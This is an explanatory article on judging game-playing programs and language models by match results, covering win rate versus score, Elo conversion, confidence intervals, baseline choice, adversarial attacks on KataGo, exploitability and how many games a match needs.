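# Comparing game-playing programs by match results: win rates, paired games and how many games are enough

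## How a match between two programs is scored

A game-playing program is software that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. Some, like the chess engine Stockfish, do only this. Others are general language models that read the position as text and reply with a move. Developers compare both kinds in much the same way. They have a program play a number of games against another program, count the results and convert the count into a single figure. An opponent that stays the same across tests serves as the baseline. Engine developers use the figure to decide whether to keep a code change, and operators of public leaderboards use it to rank language models.

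### Why programs have to play each other

Grading a program without an opponent would require a record of the best move in every position. No such record exists for most games, including chess and full-size Go. The exceptions are solved games, where someone has worked out the result of perfect play. Takizawa (2023) proved by computer in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play in Othello ends in a draw, so a tester could grade an Othello program by how often its mistakes turn that draw into a loss. In Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used it as a fixed reference for rating weaker players.

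A strong engine's judgment can substitute for known correct moves, within limits. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish to judge the moves of language models and found that GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31% of its moves and o4-mini, at medium reasoning, on 4%. This is useful for weak players, but the grades are only as good as the engine, so they are not much help when the program being tested is about as strong as the engine.

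Testers measure a program's strength by having it play against others. Arpad Elo, who designed the rating system that chess still uses, wrote in 1961 that a rating should estimate a player's current strength from performance against other players (quoted in *On the Limitations of Elo*, 2022). In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a platform where language models play each other at chess, poker and the deception game Werewolf. They argue for this kind of testing because fixed question sets stop separating models once the best ones get nearly everything right, the questions leak into training data, and human or machine judges have biases. In a game like chess, the rules determine the winner without a judge, and the opponents get harder as the models improve. However, the result depends on the opponent as well as the program under test.

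### Win rate and score

Suppose program A plays the baseline 100 times, wins 40 games, draws 40 and loses 20. Its *win rate*, the share of games won, is 40%. Its *score* counts each draw as half a win, which gives (40 + 40/2) / 100 = 60%. A reader who compares the 40% win rate with 50% will think A is the weaker program, although it won twice as many games as it lost. The same win rate could also go with any score from 40%, if A lost the other 60 games, to 70%, if it drew them all.

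Win rate and score differ more as draws become more common, and strong chess engines draw a lot. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg looked at nearly 100,000 games between engines of superhuman strength and found that equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* page reports a 2016 test in which Andreas Strangmüller played the engine Komodo 9.3 against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. At the slowest of the eight speeds tried, the copy with more time won 19.0% of 3,000 games, drew 76.6% and lost 4.4%, for a score of 57.3%.

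Win rate and score can rank programs differently. Kolasani and colleagues had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that picks its legal moves at random. DeepSeek-R1 won 7, drew 5 and lost 18, while Qwen2.5-Max won none, drew 29 and lost one. DeepSeek-R1 had the higher win rate, 23% to 0%, but Qwen2.5-Max had the higher score, 48% to 32%. Games were declared drawn at 200 half-moves (moves by one side), and Qwen2.5-Max's games averaged 197, so most of its games reached the limit. Each draw counts as half a point in the score, though it is debatable whether lasting that long against a random mover deserves it.

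Labels don't reliably identify which figure a table contains. Kolasani and colleagues call their main measure "Win/Loss" and compute it as ½ · (wins − losses) / games + ½. Since wins, draws and losses add up to the number of games, this simplifies to (wins + draws/2) / games, which is the score. The Chessprogramming wiki's "win ratio" is also the score. It is safest to look for the counts of wins, draws and losses, which are enough to compute either figure.

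Counting a draw as half a point is a convention that the World Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) uses in its rating regulations, as do most rating systems. It works badly when nearly every game is drawn. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) describes correspondence chess, where top players consult engines and draw about 95% of their games with each other. Ratings stagnated, and in 2023 the correspondence chess federation switched to a system by Glickman that treats draws as more likely between stronger players.

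Matches involving language models also need a rule for illegal moves, which these models sometimes propose. In Game Arena's chess, a model loses if it fails to produce a legal move in four attempts. In the random-mover test of Kolasani and colleagues, models without special training in reasoning lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions and under 3% by checkmate. Failures to follow the instructions count as losses under the test's rules, but they are poor evidence about chess skill.

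### From score to Elo difference

Chess players and engine developers usually convert the score into a rating gap, the *Elo difference*. With the score s written as a fraction, the conversion runs in both directions:

Elo difference = 400 · log10(s / (1 − s))

s = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Elo difference / 400))

The ratio s / (1 − s) is the number of points a program scores for each point it concedes. Equal programs have a ratio of 1 and an Elo difference of 0. A ratio of 10 corresponds to a difference of 400 Elo, where the 400 only sets the size of the unit.

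| Elo difference | Expected score | Points taken per point conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 1.03 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10.00 |

Program A's score of 60% puts it 400 · log10(1.5), or about 70 Elo, above the baseline. (FIDE's official table, which follows a slightly different curve, gives 72.) Using the win rate of 40% in the formula by mistake gives −70, which wrongly rates program A below the baseline. Berg points out that the formula predicts an expected score, which equals the chance of winning only when there are no draws.

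Near equality, the conversion from score to Elo is almost a straight line. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives the slope as 694, so one percentage point of score is worth about 7 Elo. The curve is steeper further out, where going from 90% to 91% is worth about 20 Elo. The formula gives no finite rating gap for a score of 100%, so FIDE lists a notional 800. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) instead adds one imaginary draw to every record. This keeps the rating finite but makes it depend on the length of the match. Against a single opponent, 20 wins out of 20 give 645 Elo, and 100 out of 100 give 921.

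Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so every rating list needs an arbitrary zero. Game Arena sets its lowest-rated model at 0. On that scale, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,648 in chess and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1,459. The gap of 188 Elo gives Gemini 4 Carbon an expected score of about 75% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 1,648 is not comparable with a human player's FIDE rating, which uses a different zero.

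Elo also assumes that strength lies on one scale, so that the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C. Real results can violate this assumption. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. The first two results convert to 35 and 14 Elo, and their sum predicts that A will beat C in only about 57% of games. Results can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained programs to play the card game Exploding Kittens and found such cycles in 15% of the trios among the top 20. No single list of ratings can reproduce a cycle. The assumption doesn't affect the Elo difference between one program and one baseline, which is just the score in other units, but it matters when someone uses Elo to predict a match that nobody has played.

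### One match is a sample

The 100 games between program A and the baseline are a *sample*, used to estimate the *true value*, which is the score A would reach in an endless run of games against the same baseline under the same conditions. Another 100 games might give a score of 56% or 63% even if neither program changed.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a sample result and the true value. For A's match it is about 3.7 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it in parentheses next to each AI evaluation result, so A's result would be written as 60% (3.7%).

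A *95% confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. For A, the range is roughly 53% to 67%, or about 20 to 125 Elo. The method produces ranges that cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples if its assumptions hold, including that the games do not influence one another. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the method. Any one interval either contains the true value or misses it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read statistics, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain such an interval is.

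In the Game Arena chess ratings, Gemini 3.8 Flash is second with 1,459 (interval 1,422 to 1,496) and GPT-6 Astra is third with 1,437 (1,400 to 1,467). Each model's interval contains the other's rating, so another batch of games could easily reverse their order.

Testers usually want a verdict as well as a range, and a verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* occurs when two programs are equally strong and the test declares one of them better. Suppose a tester announces a difference whenever either side scores 58% or more in 100 games. If the programs are equal and draw 40% of their games, this happens in about 5% of matches, the customary rate. As Greenland and colleagues explain, the 5% describes how often the test errs over many uses when there is no difference to find, not the chance that a particular announcement is wrong. If a developer tests 100 changes that all do nothing,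 the test will declare about five of them better or worse by luck, and all of those verdicts will be false.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real difference. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size. If A is truly 50 Elo stronger than the baseline, the 58% rule detects the difference in somewhat fewer than half of 100-game matches, while researchers often plan for a power of 80%. A 100-game match that detects no difference is therefore weak evidence that two programs are equal.

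### What else decides a result

Besides strength, a result depends on who starts, on chance in the game and on chance in the programs.

In chess, White moves first and has a small advantage. In Go, Black moves first, and White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate. The Elo formula doesn't account for who moves first, so testers usually have each program play half its games with each colour. In Game Arena, for example, each pair of models plays 40 chess games, with each model playing White in 20. Without this split, the first-move advantage affects the result. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested its chess models in 500 games as White and 500 as Black against each level of Stockfish, except for one model that could only play White because of its training data. That model's rating includes the benefit of always moving first. The language models in *LLM CHESS* always played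 Black, so their results include the disadvantage of moving second.

Some games involve chance from shuffled cards or dice, while chess and Go do not. Exploding Kittens is an extreme case because its deck holds one card that eliminates whoever draws it without the right defence, so a player can do everything well and still lose on the next draw. Luck also affects poker hands, though less abruptly.

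A chess match between programs can involve luck, because many programs choose their moves partly at random. A language model picks each word at random, according to probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely word. The same model can therefore play different games from the same position. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing such tests, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published results of two rival models. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results more consistent, because this also changes the behaviour being tested.

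Two programs with no randomness play the same game every time they start from the same position with the same colours, so a hundred such games give no more information than one. Chess testers therefore commonly start games from an opening book, a collection of standard first moves. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* used one to get varied games.

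## What a win rate against a baseline measures

Developers rarely care about a win rate for its own sake. They usually want to go from "program A beats baseline B" to "A is strong", and that takes three premises:

1. A would also outscore B in an endless run of games, so the result is not luck.
2. B is a strong player by some standard other than this match.
3. A program that beats a strong player also does well against other opponents.

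More games between program A and baseline B can establish whether A outscores B, but not how strong B is or how A would do against other opponents. For those questions, the choice of baseline matters more than the number of games. The usual baselines are random play, a copy or older version of the program, and a fixed strong opponent.

### Random play

The simplest baseline picks one of its legal moves at random. It needs no tuning and plays the same way in every laboratory. It can rank weak programs, such as the language models that struggled to beat it at chess. But any competent program wins almost every game against it, so further improvement hardly changes the win rate.

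*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) shows that programs of very different strength can have almost the same win rate against a weak baseline. The researchers trained small neural networks to play Gin Rummy, a two-player card game, and also wrote an expert program that follows fixed rules. Against random play, one network won 99.4% of its games and the expert won 99.5%, a difference of less than one game in 600. Yet the expert won 70.2% of its games against the strongest network they had at that point.

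Bad plans can also succeed against random play. When the researchers changed the Gin Rummy expert to always hold out for gin, it completed gin in 96% of 600 games against random play. The same change cut its win rate against the champion from 70% to 15%.

### A copy or an older version

A program's expected score against an exact copy of itself is 50% if each copy moves first in half the games. This is true however strong the program is, so the result doesn't measure its strength.

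An older version is a better baseline, because the score at least shows whether the program has improved against that opponent. In the Gin Rummy study, one network beat its parent in 61% of games after three million steps of training. But if the parent was weak, the new network may still be weak too. If the developer then makes the new network the next baseline, the next win rate is against a different opponent and can't be compared with the first.

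The study's main results show how much testing against an older version can miss. PPO and TRPO are training algorithms, and the final network combines TRPO with several other improvements.

| Network | Win rate against the old champion | Win rate against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, two million steps | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| TRPO, two million steps | 50.5% | 22.5% |
| Old champion | (itself) | about 30% |
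| Final network | 51.4% | 34.2% ± 2.1 |

The early and final TRPO networks do about equally well against the old champion, but the final network wins one and a half times as many games as the early one against the expert. The final network's 51.4% win rate against the champion is no real evidence that it is the stronger player, because the uncertainty over 2,000 games is about two percentage points either way.

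### A fixed strong opponent

The win rate against the expert is the more useful measure because the expert is strong and never changes. For any hand, it works out the arrangement with the least deadwood. It takes the face-up card only if that lowers the deadwood, discards whatever leaves the least, and knocks as soon as the rules allow. It doesn't try to guess the opponent's cards. It can play 600 games in about two minutes, so large tests are quick to run.

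Kelidari and colleagues tested the expert's strength against a search program that deals the unseen cards at random, plays out the hand and repeats this many times before each move. With 120 of these trial runs per move, the program won only 26% of its games. A version that could see the expert's cards won 41% with ten trial runs per move and 85% with 120. This is decent evidence that the expert is hard to beat, but not that it is close to perfect. A network that wins 50% of its games against the expert would be as good as a sensible set of rules.

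Some baselines are already known from other matches or studies. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a program called KLENT at 9 × 9 Go against two older programs, GnuGo and Pachi. Pachi reportedly reached 7 dan on the KGS Go server, which puts it in the top 1% of players there. Earlier studies also used both programs, which makes results easier to compare. In poker, GTO Wizard AI serves as a similar baseline. Stockfish's adjustable strength settings offer a range of chess baselines, but the margins between settings are inconsistent.

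Identifying a baseline requires its settings as well as its name. In *From Imitation to Interaction*, Klačan and Zhang (2026) trained programs for the card game Schnapsen and tested them against RdeepBot, which samples possible deals and looks a set number of moves ahead. Their program RL-D2 won 68.0% of 10,000 games when RdeepBot looked ahead to depth 2, 55.5% at depth 4 and 48.6% at depth 8, so whether it beats RdeepBot depends on the depth setting.

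RdeepBot's strength is also doubtful. Klačan and Zhang chose it after a tournament with 10,000 games per pairing, in which it beat a random player and a bot that plays its cards in a simple order of priority. It was therefore the best of three bots, but the other two were weak. They also trained their program on 1.2 million games against RdeepBot itself. Some of the program's success may therefore come from learning how RdeepBot plays, and that part would disappear against another opponent. The Gin Rummy researchers avoided this problem by never training their networks against the expert.

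### Choosing a version by its result against the baseline

Kelidari and colleagues did let the expert influence their results in another way. They saved copies of the network during training, known as *checkpoints*, and kept the one with the highest win rate against the expert. Selecting a checkpoint this way tends to inflate the headline win rate.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 30% and each plays 400 games against the expert. The standard error is 2.3 points, so some will score above 30% by luck and some below. The highest of the ten scores will be about 33.5% on average, so a developer who publishes only that score will typically overstate the checkpoint's true win rate by about 3.5 points.

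The remedy is to play new games with the chosen checkpoint, and the researchers played 2,000. They still warn that their headline figures carry "the optimism of a chosen maximum", which seems right for two reasons. First, they reported the best of several finished networks (two others reached 34.0%), so someone who repeats the training once should expect a slightly lower result. Second, they picked a checkpoint that suits one particular expert, and new games against the same expert don't correct for that. The 34.2% is a fair estimate of how the network does against this opponent, but it probably overstates how well the network plays Gin Rummy in general.

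The ± 2.1 covers only the luck of the cards in those 2,000 games, not the differences between training runs. The champion's 30% is also uncertain by about four points, because it comes from only 400 to 600 games. So the improvement from 30% to 34% is plausible but not firmly established.

### When beating a strong player proves little

Even if the baseline is strong and A beats it, A may lose to players that the baseline beats. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock wins every game against a baseline that always chooses scissors, but loses every game against a player who always chooses paper, even though the baseline beats that player. Results that form such a cycle are called *intransitive*.

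Many match results are more consistent with one another. In Gin Rummy, the expert beat the final network in about 66% of games, and the best network beat the search program, at 60 trial runs per move, in 69%. Adding the two Elo differences predicts that the expert should beat the search program in about 81% of games, and it won about 79%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes earlier research which found that the strategies in real games form a shape like a spinning top, where cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) are most common among middling players and rarer among very weak and very strong ones. If so, a program that beats a superhuman baseline should be very strong.

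Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training an *adversary*, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but could not see its weights.

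Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple patch stopped this, and the patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against that adversary. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched version. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, and its estimate drops only when it is too late, often one move before the capture.

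The attack's success depends on how much KataGo searches, measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched one. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 84%, but KataGo was almost certainly still losing more often than it won.

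The adversary is still weak at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On the KGS server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo converts to an Elo difference of 623, so a rating list with KataGo as its only baseline would put this novice-level program 623 points above the strongest public Go program.

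In the games against humans, the adversary was predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since their attacks carried over only partly from one version of KataGo to another. Without further training, the adversary also lost most of its games against other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are remarkable for a novice-level player but far below its 97% against KataGo.

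### Later defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

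*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports further attacks on later versions of KataGo, which had trained against the ring for longer. It also reports a new weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. *Beyond the Board*, which summarises the same project, adds a result at a higher search setting.

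| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, original | 4,096 | ring | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | ring, retrained | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | ring, retrained | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | ring, retrained | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | ring, retrained again | 56% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the adversaries and the amount of search differ between them. Still, the defences made KataGo harder to beat, and more search usually helped too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, but none of the defences they tried withstood a newly trained adversary. A clean record against every known opponent can therefore mislead testers if someone can train a new one.

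A weakness that takes a lot of computing power to find can still matter in ordinary use, because other people can exploit it without repeating the search. Training the ring adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and few opponents will do that. But a Go expert on the team of Wang and colleagues learned the trick from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, without any help from a computer.

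### Exploitability

The KataGo attacks are attempts to measure a program's *exploitability*, the most that an opponent could win from it on average by knowing exactly how it plays and responding perfectly. Researchers compare this with the *value* of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly:

exploitability of A = (best average result any opponent can get against A) − (value of the game for that opponent)

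In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every round. A player who chooses at random, with equal probability for each option, has an exploitability of 0 because no opponent can average more than 0 against them.

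When these two play each other, they break even. The most exploitable player possible gets the same result against an unexploitable baseline as the baseline would get against its own copy. A good result against B therefore puts no upper limit on A's exploitability, even when B plays perfectly, because exploitability is a maximum over all opponents and a match tests only one. A heavy defeat by B does show that A is at least that exploitable.

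Poker researchers found large gaps of this kind. A player who folds every hand is a useful yardstick. In two-player poker, this player loses the big blind, the larger forced bet, in half of the hands and the small blind, which is half as big, in the others. The average loss is 0.75 big blinds per hand, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the same figure for this player's exploitability. It would be reasonable to expect a good poker bot to be less exploitable.

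Lisý and Bowling tested this in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). Their method, *local best response*, looks up how a bot would play every hand it could hold, then uses a short search to choose a profitable reply. All the bots they tested were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, including the second- and third-best bots in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. Bots that treated groups of similar hands as identical lost over three big blinds per hand against their worst-case opponent, four times as much as always folding would lose.

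Folding every hand is still bad poker. It loses to anyone who stays in the game, while the bots near the top of the competition had beaten most of the field. A program can do well in matches and terribly on exploitability, or the reverse. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a poker program of that name, reports no discernible relationship between the two in limit hold'em, a simpler variant where researchers can calculate exploitability.

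A more recent case comes from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game built for programming competitions. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared the competition's champion, ByteRL, with a new program that samples possible hidden cards and searches for a good turn. One version of the new program won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were about even. Rubin then trained one attacker against a frozen copy of each program. By the end of training, the attacker facing ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, and the attacker facing the new program won 61.9%. The search settings differed between the head-to-head games and the attacks, and each program faced only one attacker, but these limitations probably don't explain a gap of 28 points.

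A trained attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on a program's exploitability, because a better attacker might win more. Exact figures are possible only in small games. Kelidari and colleagues repeated their grading method in one such game, a miniature form of poker called Leduc Hold'em, using a nearly perfect baseline with an exploitability of 0.026. One of their simpler learning programs lost an average of 0.085 per game to this baseline, compared with about 0.78 for random play. That is a good result, but as with the player who always chooses rock, it doesn't show how much a specialist could win.

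### Using more than one opponent

Testing A against a pool of opponents should reveal whether it beats one baseline through a quirk. In the poker tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran among ten language models, GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 95 big blinds per hundred hands. Yet it won 65% of its matches, regardless of margin, against Gemini 3 Pro, which lost only 15 per hundred overall. A tester who had used Gemini 3 Pro as the only baseline could have mistaken GPT-5 mini for a decent player.

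The drawbacks of a pool are that it requires many games and that the average depends on who is in it. Ten models make 45 pairings, so at 20,000 hands per pairing, the tournament took 900,000 hands. Grok 4 came third in that tournament with a gain of 27 big blinds per hundred hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its high average came from large wins in a few favourable pairings, such as the one with GPT-5 mini, where it won 90% of the matches. GPT-5.2, which came first, had a winning record against all nine opponents, so its ranking is much more convincing.

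When strategies are intransitive, the choice of pool can decide the whole ranking. Suppose a pool for rock-paper-scissors contains one player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and two who always choose scissors. If a tie counts as half a point, rock scores 62.5% against this pool, scissors 50% and paper 37.5%. If enough rock players are added, paper ranks first instead. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) shows that an ordinary average can put any of the three first, depending on the pool, and proposes a rating that always treats them as equal.

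However, some apparent cycles are noise. In Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among the models in their full data of about 31,000 games, but found about two in each sample of 1,000 games. Testers should therefore check that each result in a cycle is unlikely to be due to chance before giving up on a single ranking.

Where a pool takes too many resources, a frozen baseline is still much better than a moving one. Kelidari and colleagues suggest using the strongest available rule-based program, a frozen pool of rated opponents or a checkpoint saved before the comparison begins. It is important to fix the choice before tuning anything. It is also sensible to reserve one opponent for the final test and keep it out of training and checkpoint selection.

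The old version is the right baseline for a developer who only wants to know whether a new version beats it. Its strength by any outside standard doesn't matter, because the claim is only about these two programs. A series of such results can mislead, however, because each version might beat the one before it but lose to an earlier one. This is a known risk when programs learn by playing themselves.

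Playing the newest version of a program against much older ones takes little computing and can show whether training has gone in a circle. Tseng and colleagues ran this check on a Go program after nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained an adversary to beat the program and trained the program to resist an adversary. With enough search, the final program beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, so it had not gone in a circle. But it was still vulnerable to an adversary from outside this series, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final program. That adversary won 81% of its games against the final program at 512 search visits and 4% at 4,096.

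## What a short match can and cannot show

Even against a well-chosen baseline, a match result depends partly on luck, and luck has a larger effect in a short match. The size of the difference depends on how much results vary from game to game.

### The variance of one game

Give each game a result of 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If s is the true score, the *variance* is the average squared distance between a result and s. Without draws, the program wins with probability s and lands 1 − s above the average, or loses with probability 1 − s and lands s below it:

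variance = s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

With draws, it is easier to use the fact that the variance equals the average of the squared results minus the square of the average. If w is the probability of a win and d the probability of a draw, then s = w + d/2. The squared results are 1, ¼ and 0, and they average w + d/4, which is the same as s − d/4. So:

variance = s − d/4 − s² = s(1 − s) − d/4

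For equally strong players, the expected score s is ½ and the variance per game is (1 − d)/4, where d is the draw rate. Draws reduce the variance because a draw between equals scores exactly the average. But draws also pull the stronger program's score towards 50%, so a high draw rate doesn't by itself make games more informative.

If the n games of a match don't influence one another, the variance of the average result is the variance of one game divided by n. The standard error is the square root of that:

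standard error = √((s(1 − s) − d/4) / n)

The tester doesn't know the true s and d, so they use the observed values instead. Program A from the first section scored 60% in 100 games with 40% draws, which gives a standard error of √(0.14/100), or 3.7 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

Chess programmers use the same formula in percentages, and it is easy to misread. In *On engine testing again!*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, Milos wrote it with the term "win%", meaning the score. Another member, Sven Schüle, read this as the share of games won, so for a program with 46% wins and 35% draws he got a negative variance, which is impossible.

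### From standard error to interval

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the *normal approximation*, the assumption that the average of many games follows a bell curve. This assumption fails when there are few games or the score is lopsided. A program that wins 8 of 10 games gets an interval that reaches 105%, and one that wins all 10 gets an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

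The intervals are also too narrow, which is harder to notice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which a language model gets each question right or wrong. The mathematics is the same for games without draws. They chose true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated results for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time.

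Two other intervals work better for games without draws. The *Wilson interval* contains every win rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error is the one that the candidate win rate would produce. With p as the observed win rate and z = 1.96:

Wilson interval = (p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The *exact interval*, or Clopper–Pearson interval, uses no bell curve. Its lower end is the win rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at least as good as the one observed, and its upper end is the win rate that would give the same chance of a result at least as bad. It covers the true value at least 95% of the time, usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also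 chooses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results, after comparing several methods on small samples.

If there are no draws, a 70% win rate gives a best estimate of a 147 Elo advantage at all three match lengths.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Exact, in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 35% to 93% | −109 to +458 |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% | 60% to 79% | +71 to +228 |
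| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 67% to 73% | 67% to 73% | +123 to +171 |

After ten games, the winner might be over 400 Elo stronger or 100 Elo weaker. After 100 games, it is clearly the stronger program, but the gap could still be modest or large. Only the 1,000-game match gives a useful estimate of the gap, and at that length the choice of formula hardly matters.

The exact and Wilson intervals require games with two outcomes. If there are draws, a tester with plenty of games can use the normal interval with the draw term included. In a short match, the tester can ignore the draws and apply the exact method to the decisive games. This tests whether the program wins more often than it loses, but doesn't estimate its score. With 5 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, for example, the program scores 70% but wins 83% of the decisive games.

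Ciarrochi (2006), in *revised statistics table*, instead simulated 50,000 matches at each length between equal engines that drew 32% of their games, and recorded the score one engine needed before luck became an unlikely explanation. For a 5% false-positive rate, it needed 75% in 10 games, 57.5% in 100 and 52.2% in 1,000. For a 0.1% rate, it needed 95% in 10 games. With a draw rate of 12%, the 5% threshold for 10 games rose to 80%. These thresholds assume that the tester named the favourite in advance. A tester who would declare either engine the winner has twice the stated error rate.

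### The 560/√N rule

Engine developers often use a rule of thumb instead. In *Estimating ELO difference* on TalkChess, Farina asked how large the error is when a match shows a 200 Elo difference after 10 games, or after 100. The programmer H. G. Muller replied that the 95% margin is roughly 560/√N Elo, where N is the number of games. This gives ±177 Elo after 10 games and ±56 after 100.

Muller explained that the 560 came from three rounded numbers. With a draw rate of 32%, which he considered typical, the standard error of the score is about 40/√N percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, and one percentage point of score is worth about 7 Elo, so the margin is (40 × 2 × 7)/√N, or 560/√N Elo. The rule assumes roughly this draw rate and a fairly even match, and Muller limited it to scores between 25% and 75%. For more lopsided results, he suggested counting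 only the games that the favourite failed to win. An engine that scores 3 out of 100 then has a margin of over 300 Elo, the same as in a three-game match.

Kai Laskos, another member of the forum, supplied the version with the draw rate d left in:

margin in Elo ≈ 695 · √(4s(1 − s) − d) / √N

For equal engines, the numerator is 695 with no draws, 567 when a third of the games are drawn and 401 when two thirds are. One member objected that engines often draw two thirds of their games, and Muller answered that he had never seen so many draws in his own chess tests. Berg's draw rates show that the objection is right for today's top engines. In the Komodo match from the first section, with 3,000 games and 76.6% draws, the rule of thumb gives a margin of 10 Elo and the full formula gives 6. In a game like shogi, where draws are rare, the rule makes the margin about a fifth too small.

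The term "error bar" also causes some confusion. A table Schüle posted on the forum listed 28 Elo for 100 games. That is one standard error, and as Milos pointed out, a range that wide on each side covers the true value only 68% of the time. The 95% margin is twice as large, or 56 Elo. If a developer tests two versions of an engine separately and compares the results, the margin on the difference is larger by another factor of √2, or 79 Elo for two runs of 100 games.

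Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, recommended in the same thread that developers play a 100-game match, change nothing and play it again. He had seen the rating of an unchanged Crafty vary by well over 100 Elo. He added that he would draw no conclusion even from 500 games unless the score was very one-sided, and that 300 wins against 200 losses would not convince him. This seems too cautious, because if the players were equal, a given side would do that well only about once in 200,000 matches. Hyatt's distrust would make sense if the games were not independent, for instance if the engines kept repeating a few openings.

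### Clean sweeps

When a program wins every game, the useful question is how often it might still lose. Suppose its true loss rate is q and there are no draws. The chance of n straight wins is then (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the loss rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

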